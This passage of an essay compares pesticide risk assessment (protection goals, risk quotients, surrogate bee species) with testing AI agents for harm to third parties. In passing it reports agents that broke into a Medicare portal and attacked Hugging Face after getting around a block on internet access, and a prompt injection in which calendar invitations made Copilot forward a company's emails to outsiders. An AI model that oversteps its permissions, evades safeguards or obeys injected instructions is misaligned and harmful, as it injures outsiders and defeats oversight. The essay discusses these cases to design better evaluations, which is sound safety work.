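EFSA derives its goals partly from the services that species provide to people, such as pollination. PAN Europe (2024) asked how this fits a law that protects all non-target organisms, and objected that the supporting research classed some arthropods as a "disservice". When the complexity of the assessments came up at EFSA's *Ad-hoc Meeting with Pesticides Industries Associations* in December 2025, EFSA replied that oversimplifying them would force it to make more conservative assumptions.

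In June 2026 EFSA's pesticide panel unanimously endorsed a plan for the new guidance, according to the minutes of its *137th Panel Plenary meeting* (2026). The plan, published as *Protocols for the development of the guidance on the risk assessment* (Adriaanse, Arts and colleagues, 2026), covers the first tier of testing and again considers each product on its own. EU risk managers have yet to define the goals that the tests are meant to serve (EFSA, *Environmental risk assessment of pesticides*).

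The Commission has already excluded wild plants inside the treated area by limiting its request to those outside it. An earlier EFSA panel had proposed goals for plants inside fields too. Solé and colleagues point out that cropped land makes up about a third of the EU and that some wild plants grow only among crops. Those plants will have no protection goal of their own, regardless of the new test results.

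### Whom agent tests protect

Researchers who classify harm by AI agents make similar choices about scope. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 simulated records of agents at work, about half of them unsafe, to test whether AI models can recognise and diagnose unsafe behaviour. Each unsafe record has labels for the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the kind of harm that followed, such as privacy, financial, physical or reputational harm. None of the three labels identifies the victim, so a leaked medical record would be a privacy harm whether it belonged to the user or to a stranger.

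Models have difficulty classifying even the kind of harm. GPT-5.4 chose the right category for 30.2% of the unsafe records, and the best model, which was built for this sort of diagnosis, was right for 40.6%. Evaluators who also relied on a model to identify the victim would first have to check that it could.

Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Owner-Harm*, classify harm by victim, and the victim they choose is the owner, meaning whoever deploys the agent. If U(s) is the value of a situation s to the owner, s₀ is the situation before the agent acts and s′ is the situation afterwards, the agent has harmed the owner if

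U(s′) < U(s₀)

and one of its actions caused the change. The same formula would work for a third party if U measured that person's interests instead. As a protection goal it would be incomplete, because it names the entity but sets no limit other than zero and says nothing about time or place.

Zhang and Jiang argue that existing benchmarks neglect owners in favour of third parties. Their example is AgentHarm, whose 11 categories all involve someone using an agent against other people. Those third parties are targets of a malicious user, not bystanders harmed while an agent does a legitimate task. Tests can therefore leave out both owners and bystanders.

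The two researchers also show that results for one set of harms can poorly predict results for another. Their safety system blocked every harmful scenario in AgentHarm but only 4 of 27 attacks that threatened owners in a second benchmark. A general-purpose language model did about equally well on both, detecting 62.7% and 59.3%. The researchers conclude that harm to owners is not inherently harder to detect, and that their system failed because many of its rules were tied to particular software tools.

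Sorting cases by a single victim can also leave out other people who were harmed. In a 2024 demonstration included in the paper, malicious calendar invitations made Microsoft's Copilot forward a company's sensitive emails to outsiders. The paper treats the company as the victim, but the people who wrote those emails, or whose details were in them, were exposed too. A useful record of harm would list the kind of harm and everyone who suffered it.

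### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should treat people outside the conversation. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. It asks Claude to weigh the benefits of helping against how likely, severe and reversible any harm would be and how many people it would affect. When negotiating for a user, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. OpenAI's Model Spec has rules about particular harms to others, such as revealing private information about them.

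Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic's approach is closer to the US pesticide standard than to a European protection goal. A model can apply it to situations that nobody foresaw. However, neither company's document states how much harm to bystanders should prevent a model's release, so testers cannot derive a pass mark from this approach.

### A draft goal for third parties

A protection goal for third parties could use the same five parts as the goal for bees. The following draft is only an illustration.

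| Part | Draft goal |
|---|---|
| Entity | Each affected person or organisation other than the user, operator or developer |
| Attribute | Control over their own accounts, money and private information |
| Largest tolerated effect | None: no access, change or disclosure without permission |
| Time | From the start of the run until its effects end |
| Place | Every system the agent can reach, including those unrelated to its task |

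The break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal would both violate this goal, even though the direct harm at the portal seems to have been slight. An email that sends one customer's details to another would also violate it. The goal does not cover Mei Lin's safety in the hot tub, which would need its own goal, just as bumblebees need one separate from honey bees.

One objection to borrowing this format is that people have rights and insects, on most views, do not. A colony can replace lost workers, but a patient whose records an agent leaks is still harmed, even if 999 other patients keep their privacy. To address this objection, the draft protects each individual and tolerates no effect.

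For the same reason, an evaluation of AI agents has no recovery option. A beetle population can recover when other beetles move in, even though the individual beetles that died do not. A person whose stolen money is returned is better off than those beetles, but the money was still taken without her consent.

No test can show that an agent meets a limit of zero harm. If the probability of harm in each run is p, the probability of seeing no harm in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 runs without harm, a tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000, assuming the test runs resemble real use. An agent with that rate would cause harm about 1,000 times in a million runs. Any developer that releases an agent therefore accepts some risk to third parties, whether or not it publishes a figure.

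Accepting a risk is different from declaring the harm acceptable. Under the honey bee goal, an 8% loss is within the limit and nobody has to do anything about it. For people, a maximum rate of harm could be a condition for release, but each case would still be a wrong that the developer had to report and put right. Societies treat driving roughly this way. They allow it knowing that some drivers will injure strangers, and they still hold careless drivers liable. But most people injured on the roads also benefit from them, whereas Hugging Face got nothing out of OpenAI's test. That seems a good reason to demand a much lower rate when outsiders bear the risk without sharing the benefit.

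The objection is weaker when the harm is a small burden on people's time. Nobody has a right never to receive a pointless bug report, and the volunteers at curl care about the total hours they lose. A goal for them could name the project as the entity to protect and set a weekly limit, above zero, on lost hours. The limit would have to cover reports from every developer's agents combined. EU pesticide law has not combined exposures in this way for bees that encounter several products in one season.

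## The first tier: comparing expected exposure with toxicity

The first tier checks a pesticide against a protection goal with a calculation that needs only a few laboratory results and an estimate of exposure.

### The risk quotient

The calculation uses toxicity results from short-term and longer tests. Short-term tests find the dose (LD50) or the concentration in food or water (LC50) that kills half the animals. Longer tests find the highest dose that causes no observed harm to growth, reproduction or some other outcome. EPA's *Technical Overview of Ecological Risk Assessment* lists the usual tests, which include a single dose for honey bees, 96 hours in treated water for fish and about 20 weeks of treated feed for breeding birds.

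The no-effect dose is imprecise because it depends on which doses the laboratory tried. For the insecticide imidacloprid, EPA (2020) cites a 10-day study in which bees' food consumption changed significantly at 0.0018 micrograms (µg) per bee per day but not at 0.0011 µg. The true threshold could lie anywhere between the two. A separate 21-day test found no significant effect even at its highest dose, about 0.0018 µg. A test with few animals can also miss a real effect and set the no-effect dose too high, making the pesticide look safer than it is.

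Assessors then divide:

risk quotient = expected exposure / toxicity

If a model predicts a peak of 2 µg of pesticide per litre of pond water, and the LC50 for the most sensitive fish tested is 10 µg per litre, the short-term risk quotient is 0.2. EPA compares this quotient with a level of concern, which it calls a "policy tool". If the quotient is above that level, assessors look further or consider limits on use.

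| Organisms | Short-term level of concern | Short-term level for endangered species | Long-term level of concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds and wild mammals | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Fish and aquatic invertebrates | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| Honey bees | 0.4 | none specific to bees | 1.0 |

The short-term levels are below 1 because a quotient of 1 means that animals receive a dose that kills half of them. For bees, EPA chose 0.4 because, with a typical relation between dose and death, that fraction of the LD50 kills about 10%. A common formula for the relation is

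share killed = Φ(b × log₁₀ RQ)

where RQ is the risk quotient, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and b measures how steeply deaths rise with dose. With b = 3.2, a quotient of 0.4 corresponds to 10% of bees dying. With b = 1.5, the same quotient corresponds to 28%. Two pesticides can therefore have identical quotients and kill very different numbers of bees.

Levine, Giddings and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Challenges of Incorporating Higher Tier Data in Ecological Risk Assessments*, make the related point that a risk quotient does not estimate the probability of harm, so a quotient of 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of harm. Several of them worked for pesticide companies, which have an interest in moving past the first tier, but the point is correct. To get a probability, assessors would need to know how exposure varies from field to field, which the quotient reduces to a single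 number.

### One insecticide on two crops

The calculation for bees comes from guidance that EPA published in 2014 with regulators in Canada and California. Assessors estimate the concentration of pesticide in a bee's food, multiply it by the amount the bee eats in a day, and divide by the LD50.

For a sprayed crop, assessors assume that nectar and pollen contain 98 µg of pesticide per gram for every kilogram sprayed per hectare. This is a high-end figure for residues on tall grass, which stands in for flowers. For a crop grown from treated seed, they assume 1 µg per gram, however much chemical was on the seed. An adult bee that forages for nectar eats 0.292 grams a day.

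The table applies these values to imidacloprid, using the oral LD50 and the 10-day no-effect dose from EPA's 2020 document. The spray rate is 0.28 kg per hectare, or a quarter of a pound per acre.

| Step | Sprayed crop | Seed-treated crop |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed residue in food | 98 × 0.28 = 27.4 µg per gram | 1 µg per gram |
| Food eaten per day | 0.292 g | 0.292 g |
| Dose per bee per day | 8.0 µg | 0.292 µg |
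| Short-term quotient (LD50 = 0.0039 µg) | about 2,050 | about 75 |
| Long-term quotient (no-effect dose = 0.0011 µg) | about 7,300 | about 265 |

The short-term level of concern is 0.4 and the long-term level is 1, so imidacloprid fails by a wide margin on both crops.

A seed treatment passes the short-term screen if its LD50 is at least 0.292 / 0.4 = 0.73 µg per bee. EPA classes anything with an LD50 below 2 µg per bee as highly toxic to bees, so a highly toxic seed treatment can still pass. Passing such a treatment is reasonable if real nectar rarely contains more than 1 µg of pesticide per gram, but unsafe if it often does.

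If a pesticide fails the first tier, the company or EPA can replace the assumed residues with measured ones. When EPA did this for imidacloprid, the highest short-term quotient for a crop that was only sprayed was 32, for oranges. The comparison with 2,050 is rough because the measurements may come from different spray rates, but the default evidently overstated exposure many times over. The refined quotient was still 80 times the level of concern.

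EPA's 2016 assessment also set a threshold for whole colonies of 25 parts per billion in nectar, below which it considered effects on hives unlikely (Spudman's *EPA report* (2016)). A bee that eats 0.292 grams of such nectar a day swallows 0.0073 µg of imidacloprid, which gives a short-term quotient of 1.9. Imidacloprid would therefore fail the first tier at a concentration that EPA thought colonies could withstand. Both results can be right, because the screen uses deaths of individual bees and a colony can replace some of its workers.

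### The European versions

EU assessors arrange the same division differently. They divide the toxicity value by an assessment factor, which allows for untested species and for differences between the laboratory and the field:

regulatory acceptable concentration = toxicity value / assessment factor

In the first tier, assessors divide a toxicity value by a safety factor, and a pesticide passes if its predicted environmental concentration stays below the result. For fish and aquatic invertebrates, the factor is 100 for a short-term LC50 and 10 for a long-term no-effect concentration. If the LC50 is 20 µg per litre, the predicted concentration must stay below 0.2 µg per litre.

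An assessment factor of 100 is equivalent to a level of concern of 0.01, which is 50 times stricter than the US figure of 0.5 for aquatic animals. In this example, a predicted concentration of 1 µg per litre is five times the European limit, but the US quotient is only 0.05. The two systems use different models to predict the concentration, so this does not make the European system 50 times stricter overall.

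For bees, the older European screen used a hazard quotient:

hazard quotient = grams applied per hectare / LD50 in µg per bee

Regulators required further assessment if the quotient exceeded 50. Its units don't cancel, so it has no direct physical meaning. The threshold came from experience with sprays, where products with lower quotients had seldom caused reported bee kills.

The European hazard quotient does not estimate what a bee eats. For a spray with the same LD50 by mouth and by contact, a hazard quotient of 50 is equivalent to a US quotient of 0.12 for contact and 1.4 for food. The spray would just pass the European screen and would also pass the US contact calculation, but its food quotient would be more than three times the US level of concern.

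This matters most for a systemic insecticide, one that moves through the plant and can reach its nectar. The hazard quotient includes grams applied per hectare but not uptake by the plant, concentration in nectar, or the number of days bees feed. Two chemicals with the same application rate and LD50 therefore have the same hazard quotient, even if one stays on the leaf and breaks down overnight while the other is in the nectar for weeks. With treated seed, the chemical goes into the soil and no spray lands on bees, so the experience behind the threshold of 50 doesn't apply.

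### Why regulators make the screen pessimistic

Regulators usually don't investigate further once a pesticide passes the first tier for a group of species. In the imidacloprid review, land plants in tests tolerated twice the maximum single spray rate, which is a quarter of a pound per acre, so EPA did not model their exposure or estimate their risk. That was sensible for an insecticide's effects on plants, but it meant that no later step could correct a mistake in the plant tests.

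If a screen fails a harmless pesticide, the company can run another test. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pesticides are harmful. A lenient screen that passes 10% of the harmful ones and fails 10% of the harmless ones misses 10 hazards and leads to 90 needless tests. A strict screen that passes 1% of the harmful ones and fails half of the harmless ones misses one hazard and leads to 450 needless tests. The strict screen misses nine fewer hazards but leads to 360 more needless tests, so it is the better choice if missing one hazard is worse than running 40 needless tests.

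EPA's *How We Assess Risks to Pollinators* describes the first tier as a screen that uses the most sensitive toxicity results and assumptions likely to overestimate exposure. EFSA's 2013 bee guidance required every tier to achieve the appropriate level of protection, so a cheap early test may be less precise than a field study but must not be less protective.

A quotient can raise a false alarm by assuming that a bird eats seeds it cannot swallow. Imidacloprid on treated seed gave short-term quotients of up to 99 for small and medium-sized birds. EPA then noted that a 20-gram songbird cannot swallow a cotton, soybean or field corn seed, and discounted the risk from those seeds for birds of that size. The concern about wheat and sorghum seeds remained, because a small bird could exceed EPA's threshold, the level of concern, by eating less than one treated seed.

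Critics object that combining several cautious assumptions exaggerates the danger. One commenter on the imidacloprid review argued that using the most sensitive result for all aquatic invertebrates ignored the diversity of real communities. EPA found that new tests of imidacloprid and three related insecticides on seven invertebrate species did not significantly change its conclusions. So the objection doesn't hold for imidacloprid, though it might for a pesticide that only one unusual species is sensitive to.

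A false alarm can lead to restrictions on a product's use as well as more testing. Under a separate EPA policy, the short-term result from the first tier helps determine which labels restrict spraying where beekeepers have brought in hives under contract to pollinate a crop. A screen that nearly every product fails also saves little effort, because nearly every product then needs the expensive tests too. According to Levine and colleagues, the first tier is valuable when it identifies uses that need no further evaluation or points to a specific concern.

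### When the first tier measures only death

Pessimistic exposure estimates do not help much if the test measures the wrong outcome. Suppose a seed treatment has an LD50 of 1 µg per bee. Its short-term quotient is 0.292 / 1 = 0.29, so it passes. Now suppose that 0.05 µg a day leaves foragers unable to find their way home. The quotient for that effect would be 5.8, but nobody calculates it because the laboratory recorded deaths but did not test navigation.

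The bees might still be safe if real residues were 60 times lower than the default. A forager would then get about 0.005 µg a day, a tenth of the dose that disorients it. The high default estimate would happen to make up for the missing test, but it would not do so for an effect that occurred at a thousandth of the lethal dose.

A test that measures only deaths among adult bees can miss a pesticide's harm to larvae. Insect growth regulators, for example, prevent young insects from moulting properly. Adult bees have finished moulting and may survive a dose that would kill larvae.

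For a long time, the main test the US required for bees measured how many adults died after contact with the pesticide. Field tests could follow if the laboratory tests indicated harm. EPA's *Guidance on Exposure and Effects Testing for Assessing Risks to Bees* (2016) lists a fuller first tier, with tests of adults that swallow the pesticide, tests of larvae, a 10-day study of repeated doses in adults and a 21-day study of larvae. EPA planned to write the full set into its regulations, but the guidance was not binding.

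### Whether a benchmark can clear an agent

An ordinary benchmark gives an agent typical tasks and the tools it is supposed to have. If the agent harms third parties in few of those runs, that is evidence about typical use, but it is not a good reason to stop testing, because a screen would use deliberately bad conditions rather than roughly average ones.

A designer measuring skill would remove impossible tasks like those behind the break-in at Hugging Face, but a designer screening for harm to outsiders would include them on purpose, because an agent with no legitimate way to succeed has more reason to try an illegitimate one.

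Some of the research described earlier is closer to a screen. Jones and colleagues searched for wording that made harm more likely, and Zhou and colleagues put a hazard in most of their booking scenarios. A failure in either test is a good reason to investigate further. If an agent passes, we learn something about the harms those researchers chose, but it could decline every dangerous spa booking and still break into a statistics portal, just as a pesticide test that counts only dead bees can miss other kinds of harm.

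### What could stand in for dose

Toxicologists can work with a few dozen bees because more poison generally does more harm. A large dose makes an effect visible in a small group, and if bees tolerate the large dose, they should tolerate a smaller one. There are exceptions, notably among chemicals that act on hormones. An equivalent test for agents would need a variable that evaluators can increase, and some assurance that harm rises with it.

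The number of copies is the simplest candidate. Doubling the number of runs doubles the expected number of harmful ones, much as spraying more hectares exposes more bees. The relation is less simple when agents interact, as they did before the Hugging Face attack, or when they use up a shared resource, such as the time of curl's volunteers. Raising the number also requires running the extra copies, whereas a toxicologist can raise the dose without using more bees.

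A long run might also be the worst case. If every step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a run of 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of causing some. But extra steps can make an agent safer if it uses them to check its work or ask permission.

Permissions seem closest to dose, because an agent given access to email can still do everything it could do before and can also write to strangers. Adding a permission never reduces the harm an agent could do, but it can reduce the harm the agent actually does. The agent in the Medicare case broke into a government portal after failing to get non-public data elsewhere, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first got around a block on internet access. With legitimate access to what they needed, they might not have broken into the portal or attacked Hugging Face. Evaluators would therefore have to test several levels of permissions, because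 testing only the most generous could miss harm that appears when permissions are tight.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can calculate an upper limit on third parties' exposure to an agent. A field sprayed with 280 grams of insecticide per hectare cannot expose wildlife to more than that amount, so an assessor can choose a pessimistic figure and be fairly sure that reality is no worse. An agent, however, can increase exposure by finding a way into a new system. An assessor who had trusted OpenAI's block on internet access would have put Hugging Face's exposure at zero, which would have made the risk quotient zero however dangerous the agent was.

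### A screening test for agents

Evaluators could still borrow the form of the calculation. As shown earlier, if n runs produce no harm, the harm rate could still be as high as about 3/n. If a developer expects D runs a year and has decided that at most H harmful runs a year are tolerable as a condition of release, a cautious quotient would be

quotient = (3/n) × D / H

If an agent has 3,000 clean test runs, a million expected runs in use and a limit of 10 harmful ones, its quotient is 100 and it fails. The developer would need 300,000 clean runs to bring the quotient down to 1, or 3 million with an assessment factor of 10 to allow for differences between the test and real use.

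For serious harms, counting failures under ordinary conditions usually takes too much testing for a first tier. Evaluators would have to make harm more likely, as toxicologists do when they raise the dose. They could mix impossible tasks with feasible ones, leave other people's passwords where the agent will find them, and place simulated outside organisations within its reach. They could also run many copies of the agent together and repeat the test with wide and narrow permissions. They would need to record everything the agent read, copied or changed.

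Such a test also needs controls. Laboratories that test bees normally give one group a known poison to confirm that the test can detect a toxic dose. Evaluators could include an agent deliberately made careless, and distrust the test if that agent passes. They would also need harmless tasks, like the safe bookings Zhou and colleagues included.

An agent that fails the screen would not necessarily be dangerous in everyday use. The developer could narrow its permissions or pay for a more realistic test, as a pesticide company can. But no equation converts the harm rate under provocation into the everyday rate, and nobody has the data to choose an assessment factor for the difference. It would be safer to let a pass excuse an agent from further tests only for the harms the screen was built to detect, and only for the version and permissions that the evaluators tested. Similarly, if a pesticide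 passes at one spray rate and the company wants to double that rate, it has to redo the calculation.

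## Choosing which species to test and what to measure

The bee quotients for imidacloprid all come from tests on one species, the western honey bee, and the short-term quotient is based only on deaths. There are more than 20,000 bee species, and a pesticide can affect a bee in many ways without killing it. Regulators therefore have to pick a few species to test and a few outcomes, called endpoints, to measure.

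### Why a few species stand for all

Regulators choose a surrogate species largely because laboratories can work with it. *Overview of the testing and assessment of effects of microbial pesticides* lists the main considerations as commercial availability, how well the species does in a laboratory, and ease of handling. The honey bee scores well on all three. According to *Sensitivity to imidacloprid insecticide varies among some social and solitary bee species*, it became the usual test pollinator because researchers could easily get it. Aquatic tests usually use an alga, a water flea and a fish. Hofman, in *Ecotoxicological bioassays*, presents this set as a compromise between covering different levels of the food chain and keeping the tests few, quick and cheap.

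When every laboratory tests the same standard bee species with the same procedure, regulators can also compare a new insecticide with one tested decades ago. But the methods cover very few kinds of bee. *From Plant Metabolites to Pollinator Safety* examined the bee-testing documents of the OECD, which publishes international test methods, and found that 70% concern honey bees, 20% bumblebees and 10% mason bees. None concern stingless bees, a large tropical group. About 70% of bee species nest in the ground, but according to *Are Botanical Biopesticides Safe for Bees (Hymenoptera, Apoidea)?* the protocols omit them because they are hard to breed and handle.

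None of these reasons has anything to do with whether other bees react to a pesticide as honey bees do.

### How typical the honey bee is

Arena and Sgolastra (2014), in *A meta-analysis comparing the sensitivity of bees to pesticides*, searched the literature for laboratory results on honey bees and other bees that had received the same pesticide in the same kind of test. They found 150 such comparisons, covering 19 other species and 53 pesticides, and calculated for each

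R = honey bee's LD50 / other species' LD50

R is the honey bee's LD50 divided by the other bee species' LD50 (or the same ratio of LC50s). If R is above 1, the other species is more sensitive. The median was 0.57, so in a typical comparison it took almost twice as much pesticide to kill half of the other bees as half of the honey bees. The other species was more sensitive in 53 comparisons (35.3%) and more than ten times as sensitive in eight (5.3%). R ranged from 0.001 to 2,085.7, with the highest value for a stingless bee and the insecticide thiacloprid.

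EFSA drew on this result when it proposed an extra assessment factor of 10 for other bees. Dividing the honey bee's LD50 by 10 would have covered 142 of the 150 comparisons, but 88 of the comparisons involve just three species, all of which farmers use as pollinators. Nine of the 19 species had a median ratio above 1, and six of those nine were stingless bees, the group without an OECD test document. Some of these medians rest on a single comparison, so they are weak evidence about any one species, but they suggest that the share of comparisons not covered, 5.3%, would have been different with a different selection of bees.

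The choice of species also depends on the chemical. Jütte, Wernecke and colleagues sprayed seven bee species with lambda-cyhalothrin at the highest rate permitted on oilseed rape (*Risk assessment requires several bee species to address species-specific sensitivity to insecticides*, 2023).

| Species | Dead after four days |
|---|---|
| Buff-tailed bumblebee | 11.5% |
| Red mason bee | 25.5% |
| Spring colletes bee | 37.2% |
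| Horned mason bee | 45.8% |
| Honey bee | 60.3% |
| Grey-backed mining bee | 77.8% |
| Alfalfa leafcutter bee | 100% |

The researchers sprayed the control bees with tap water, and between 2% and 11% of them died, depending on the species. To check that their method worked, they also sprayed each species with dimethoate, an older insecticide, and this time the honey bee had the highest death rate. Leafcutter bees were significantly less likely than honey bees to die from dimethoate, although lambda-cyhalothrin had killed all the leafcutters, so no single conversion factor can turn honey bee results into leafcutter results for both chemicals.

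A factor of 10 is too small for some insecticides. Arena and Sgolastra found a median ratio above 1 only for neonicotinoids, the class that includes imidacloprid. *Different Sensitivity of Flower-Visiting Diptera to a Neonicotinoid Insecticide* combined the available data for one neonicotinoid and estimated that protecting 95% of species would require a dose about 100 times below the honey bee's LD50.

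### Differences that a safety factor cannot cover

An assessment factor allows for bees that are more sensitive to the same dose, but not for exposure by a route the assessment leaves out, because multiplying an estimated exposure of zero still gives zero. Honey bees live in hives and take in pesticides mainly through pollen and nectar. Rondeau points out in *Digging below the surface* that more than 80% of bee species nest or spend the winter underground, where residues can remain in the soil. When she offered bumblebee queens a choice of soils, they tended to prefer the contaminated ones. Leafcutter bees line their nests with pieces of leaf, which gives their larvae another source of exposure that honey bees don't have.

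Two species can have the same LD50 in the laboratory and still differ in what a death means for the population. *Bees and pesticide regulation*, by Sgolastra, Medrzycki and colleagues, explains that a populous honey bee colony can lose many workers and recover. A solitary bee builds her nest, collects food and lays eggs by herself, so her death ends her breeding. Suppose a spray kills 10% of the foragers of both kinds. The honey bee colony has fewer workers for a while but its queen keeps laying, whereas one in ten of the solitary females leaves no more young.

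### From a handful of species to a safe dose

Instead of applying one factor to the honey bee, assessors can test several species and estimate how sensitivity varies among the rest. The result is called a species sensitivity distribution. They take the logarithm of each species' toxicity value, because sensitivities differ by multiples, and calculate the mean m and the standard deviation s. They then assume that the logarithms for all species, tested or not, follow a normal curve. On such a curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so

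log₁₀ HC5 = m − 1.645 × s

HC5 is the concentration harmful to 5% of species. The equivalent for a dose given to each animal is usually called HD5. Assessors divide either value by an assessment factor to get the level they treat as safe.

In *Interspecific sensitivity of bees towards dimethoate and implications for environmental risk assessment*, Uhl, Franke and colleagues (2016) measured LD50s for five European wild bee species. The table also includes the honey bee value they took from the literature.

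| Species | LD50 (µg per bee) | log₁₀ LD50 |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 0.18 | −0.745 |
| Sweat bee (*Lasioglossum malachurum*) | 0.20 | −0.699 |
| Yellow-legged mining bee | 0.73 | −0.137 |
| Ivy bee | 1.14 | 0.057 |
| Red mason bee (female) | 4.29 | 0.632 |
| Buff-tailed bumblebee | 5.13 | 0.710 |

The logarithms have a mean of −0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.627, so log₁₀ HD5 = −0.030 − 1.645 × 0.627 = −1.061, and the HD5 is 0.087 µg per bee. With an assessment factor of 5, chosen here only for illustration, the safe dose would be 0.017 µg per bee.

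Uhl and colleagues also included published values for two more mason bee species and obtained an HD5 of 0.08 µg, with a lower confidence limit of 0.02 µg. That limit is about the same as the honey bee's LD50 divided by 10. For dimethoate, then, testing honey bees and dividing by 10 works about as well as testing many species. The researchers caution that this may not hold for neonicotinoids. Honey bees are unusually sensitive to dimethoate, which makes the rule more likely to work for it.

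The protection an HD5 gives depends on the data used to calculate it. Here the data are LD50s, so at 0.087 µg the most sensitive 5% of species would lose half or more of the exposed bees, and many other species would lose some. The assessment factor has to allow for those losses. Five percent of 20,000 bee species is also 1,000 species. Uhl and colleagues object that the method treats the most sensitive species as expendable, although they might all fill the same role in an ecosystem.

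The calculation also extrapolates, because the HD5 in the example is half the lowest measured value. It therefore depends on the assumed shape of the curve in a region with no data, and six values provide little evidence about that shape. Even if the normal curve is right, the exact 95% lower limit for six values is m − 3.71 × s, which here is 0.004 µg, a twentieth of the estimate.

The most doubtful assumption is that the tested species are a fair sample of all species. Leaving out the sweat bee, the smallest of the six, raises the HD5 by half, to 0.13 µg. Researchers can buy mason bees and bumblebees from breeders, but they have to catch sweat bees in the wild. EFSA had proposed adding the red mason bee and the buff-tailed bumblebee to the standard tests, and these were the least sensitive species in the study, with LD50s 24 and 29 times the honey bee's. All five wild species are also common.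 Testing more species doesn't make the sample more representative if they are chosen because they are easy to obtain.

### Counting deaths and measuring behaviour

To measure those LD50s, the researchers put a drop of insecticide on each bee and counted the dead after 48 hours. Tosi (2022) found that risk assessment and most research on bee health focus on such lethal effects. But a bee that survives may still be in poor condition. In the spraying experiment by Jütte and colleagues, most abnormal behaviour appeared within hours, but some red mason bees and mining bees were still behaving abnormally four days later.

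Sgolastra and colleagues list other sublethal effects of neonicotinoids, including poorer learning and orientation, weaker immunity and fewer offspring. They want simple tests of memory in the first tier. One such test uses a bee's reflex to extend its tongue when sugar touches its antennae. The experimenter presents a smell together with sugar several times, then the smell alone, and sees whether the bee still extends its tongue.

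Such tests cost more partly because the effects are smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two proportions p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Twelve bees per group are enough to detect a pesticide that raises deaths from 5% to 50%, but detecting one that lowers the share of foragers that find their way home from 85% to 75% takes about 250 per group. For the homing test, experimenters also have to tag each bee, release it away from the hive and record whether it returns. Someone must then decide how many lost foragers a colony can withstand.

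Reproduction is even harder to measure in honey bees, although they are the most convenient species for counting deaths. Normally only the queen lays eggs, and she needs a colony around her. According to Sgolastra and colleagues, bee fertility can be measured only in field and semi-field tests, and using mason bees and bumblebees would make those tests simpler. Each female mason bee has her own nest, so researchers can count her young.

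### The third parties who appear in agent tests

People who design agent tests also have reasons to choose convenient third parties. The third parties in the booking scenarios by Zhou and colleagues are fictitious clients with allergies, medicines, pregnancies, accessibility needs or young children. The designers chose hazards that a careful human assistant would recognise. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes the OpenAgentSafety benchmark, in which simulated colleagues and customers send the agent messages. *HAICOSYSTEM* (2024) ran 8,700 simulated episodes and varied the occupations, personalities and intentions of the users, not of third parties. *BARC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary requests with risky consequences, acknowledges that its judgements about harm may not hold in every culture.

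A typical third party in these tests has a name and a record or mailbox inside the simulated workplace, so the person is easy to write into a scenario and the harm is easy to check. Such a test would miss the moderators of the German wiki, much as pesticide tests can miss ground-nesting bees, because it doesn't include the route by which the agents reached them. Adding more clients with more allergies would not add that route.

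*How public involvement can improve the science of AI* (Matias and Price, 2025) recommends involving people with experience of a problem in designing evaluations and interpreting the results. A wiki moderator or a curl volunteer could probably name several ways an agent might waste their time that a benchmark designer would not think of. People who volunteer for this work would not be a random sample of third parties either, but they would at least identify more of these problems.

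### Simulated people as stand-ins

Most of the people in agent tests are database entries or characters played by language models. Matias, in *Proxies are a promising and potentially-risky way*, asks how scientists and communities can make general claims about AI systems that adapt differently to different people. Pesticide tests use one kind of bee, the honey bee, to represent others, but agent tests use software to represent humans, so evaluators have even more reason to check the substitution.

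Two research groups have done this for users, with a customer-service benchmark called τ-bench. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people carry out its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and too alike. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas real people objected. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers.

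For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to do 18 retail tasks with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent. Simulation underestimated the agent's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of the American participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and with 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation. The average gap between simulated and real results was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. As with bees, a stand-in can represent one group fairly well and another badly. A single correction factor won't fix the results, because some are too high and others too low.

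Simulations can do better on other measures. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that models of particular people reproduced their survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they retook the survey two weeks later. But answering a survey is different from noticing that an agent has double-booked your appointment and deciding whether to complain.

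None of these studies tested simulated third parties. How much this matters depends on the endpoint. If the harm is that an agent opened someone's account without permission, evaluators can prove it from the log, whatever the account holder is like. If the harm is that a supplier gave in to pressure, or that a stranger spent three hours correcting a mistake, the result depends on how people react, and an overly cooperative simulation would make the agent look safer than it is. Unauthorised changes, like dead bees, are easy to count. Worry, lost time and damaged trust are harder to measure, as is a bee's loss of orientation.

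### How much an automated judge finds

A check for harm written before a test run finds only what its author expected. If it looks for a stolen file under one name, an agent that saves the file under another name passes. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, tried a more flexible method. They gave a language model a list of types of harm and read-only tools for inspecting the simulated computer after the agent had finished. They compared this inspector with a judge that read only the log of the agent's actions and messages.

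An example from the paper shows why the two might disagree. An agent emails a slide deck to the group its user named, and the log looks routine. But the group includes an address outside the company, which a judge can discover only by looking up the members.

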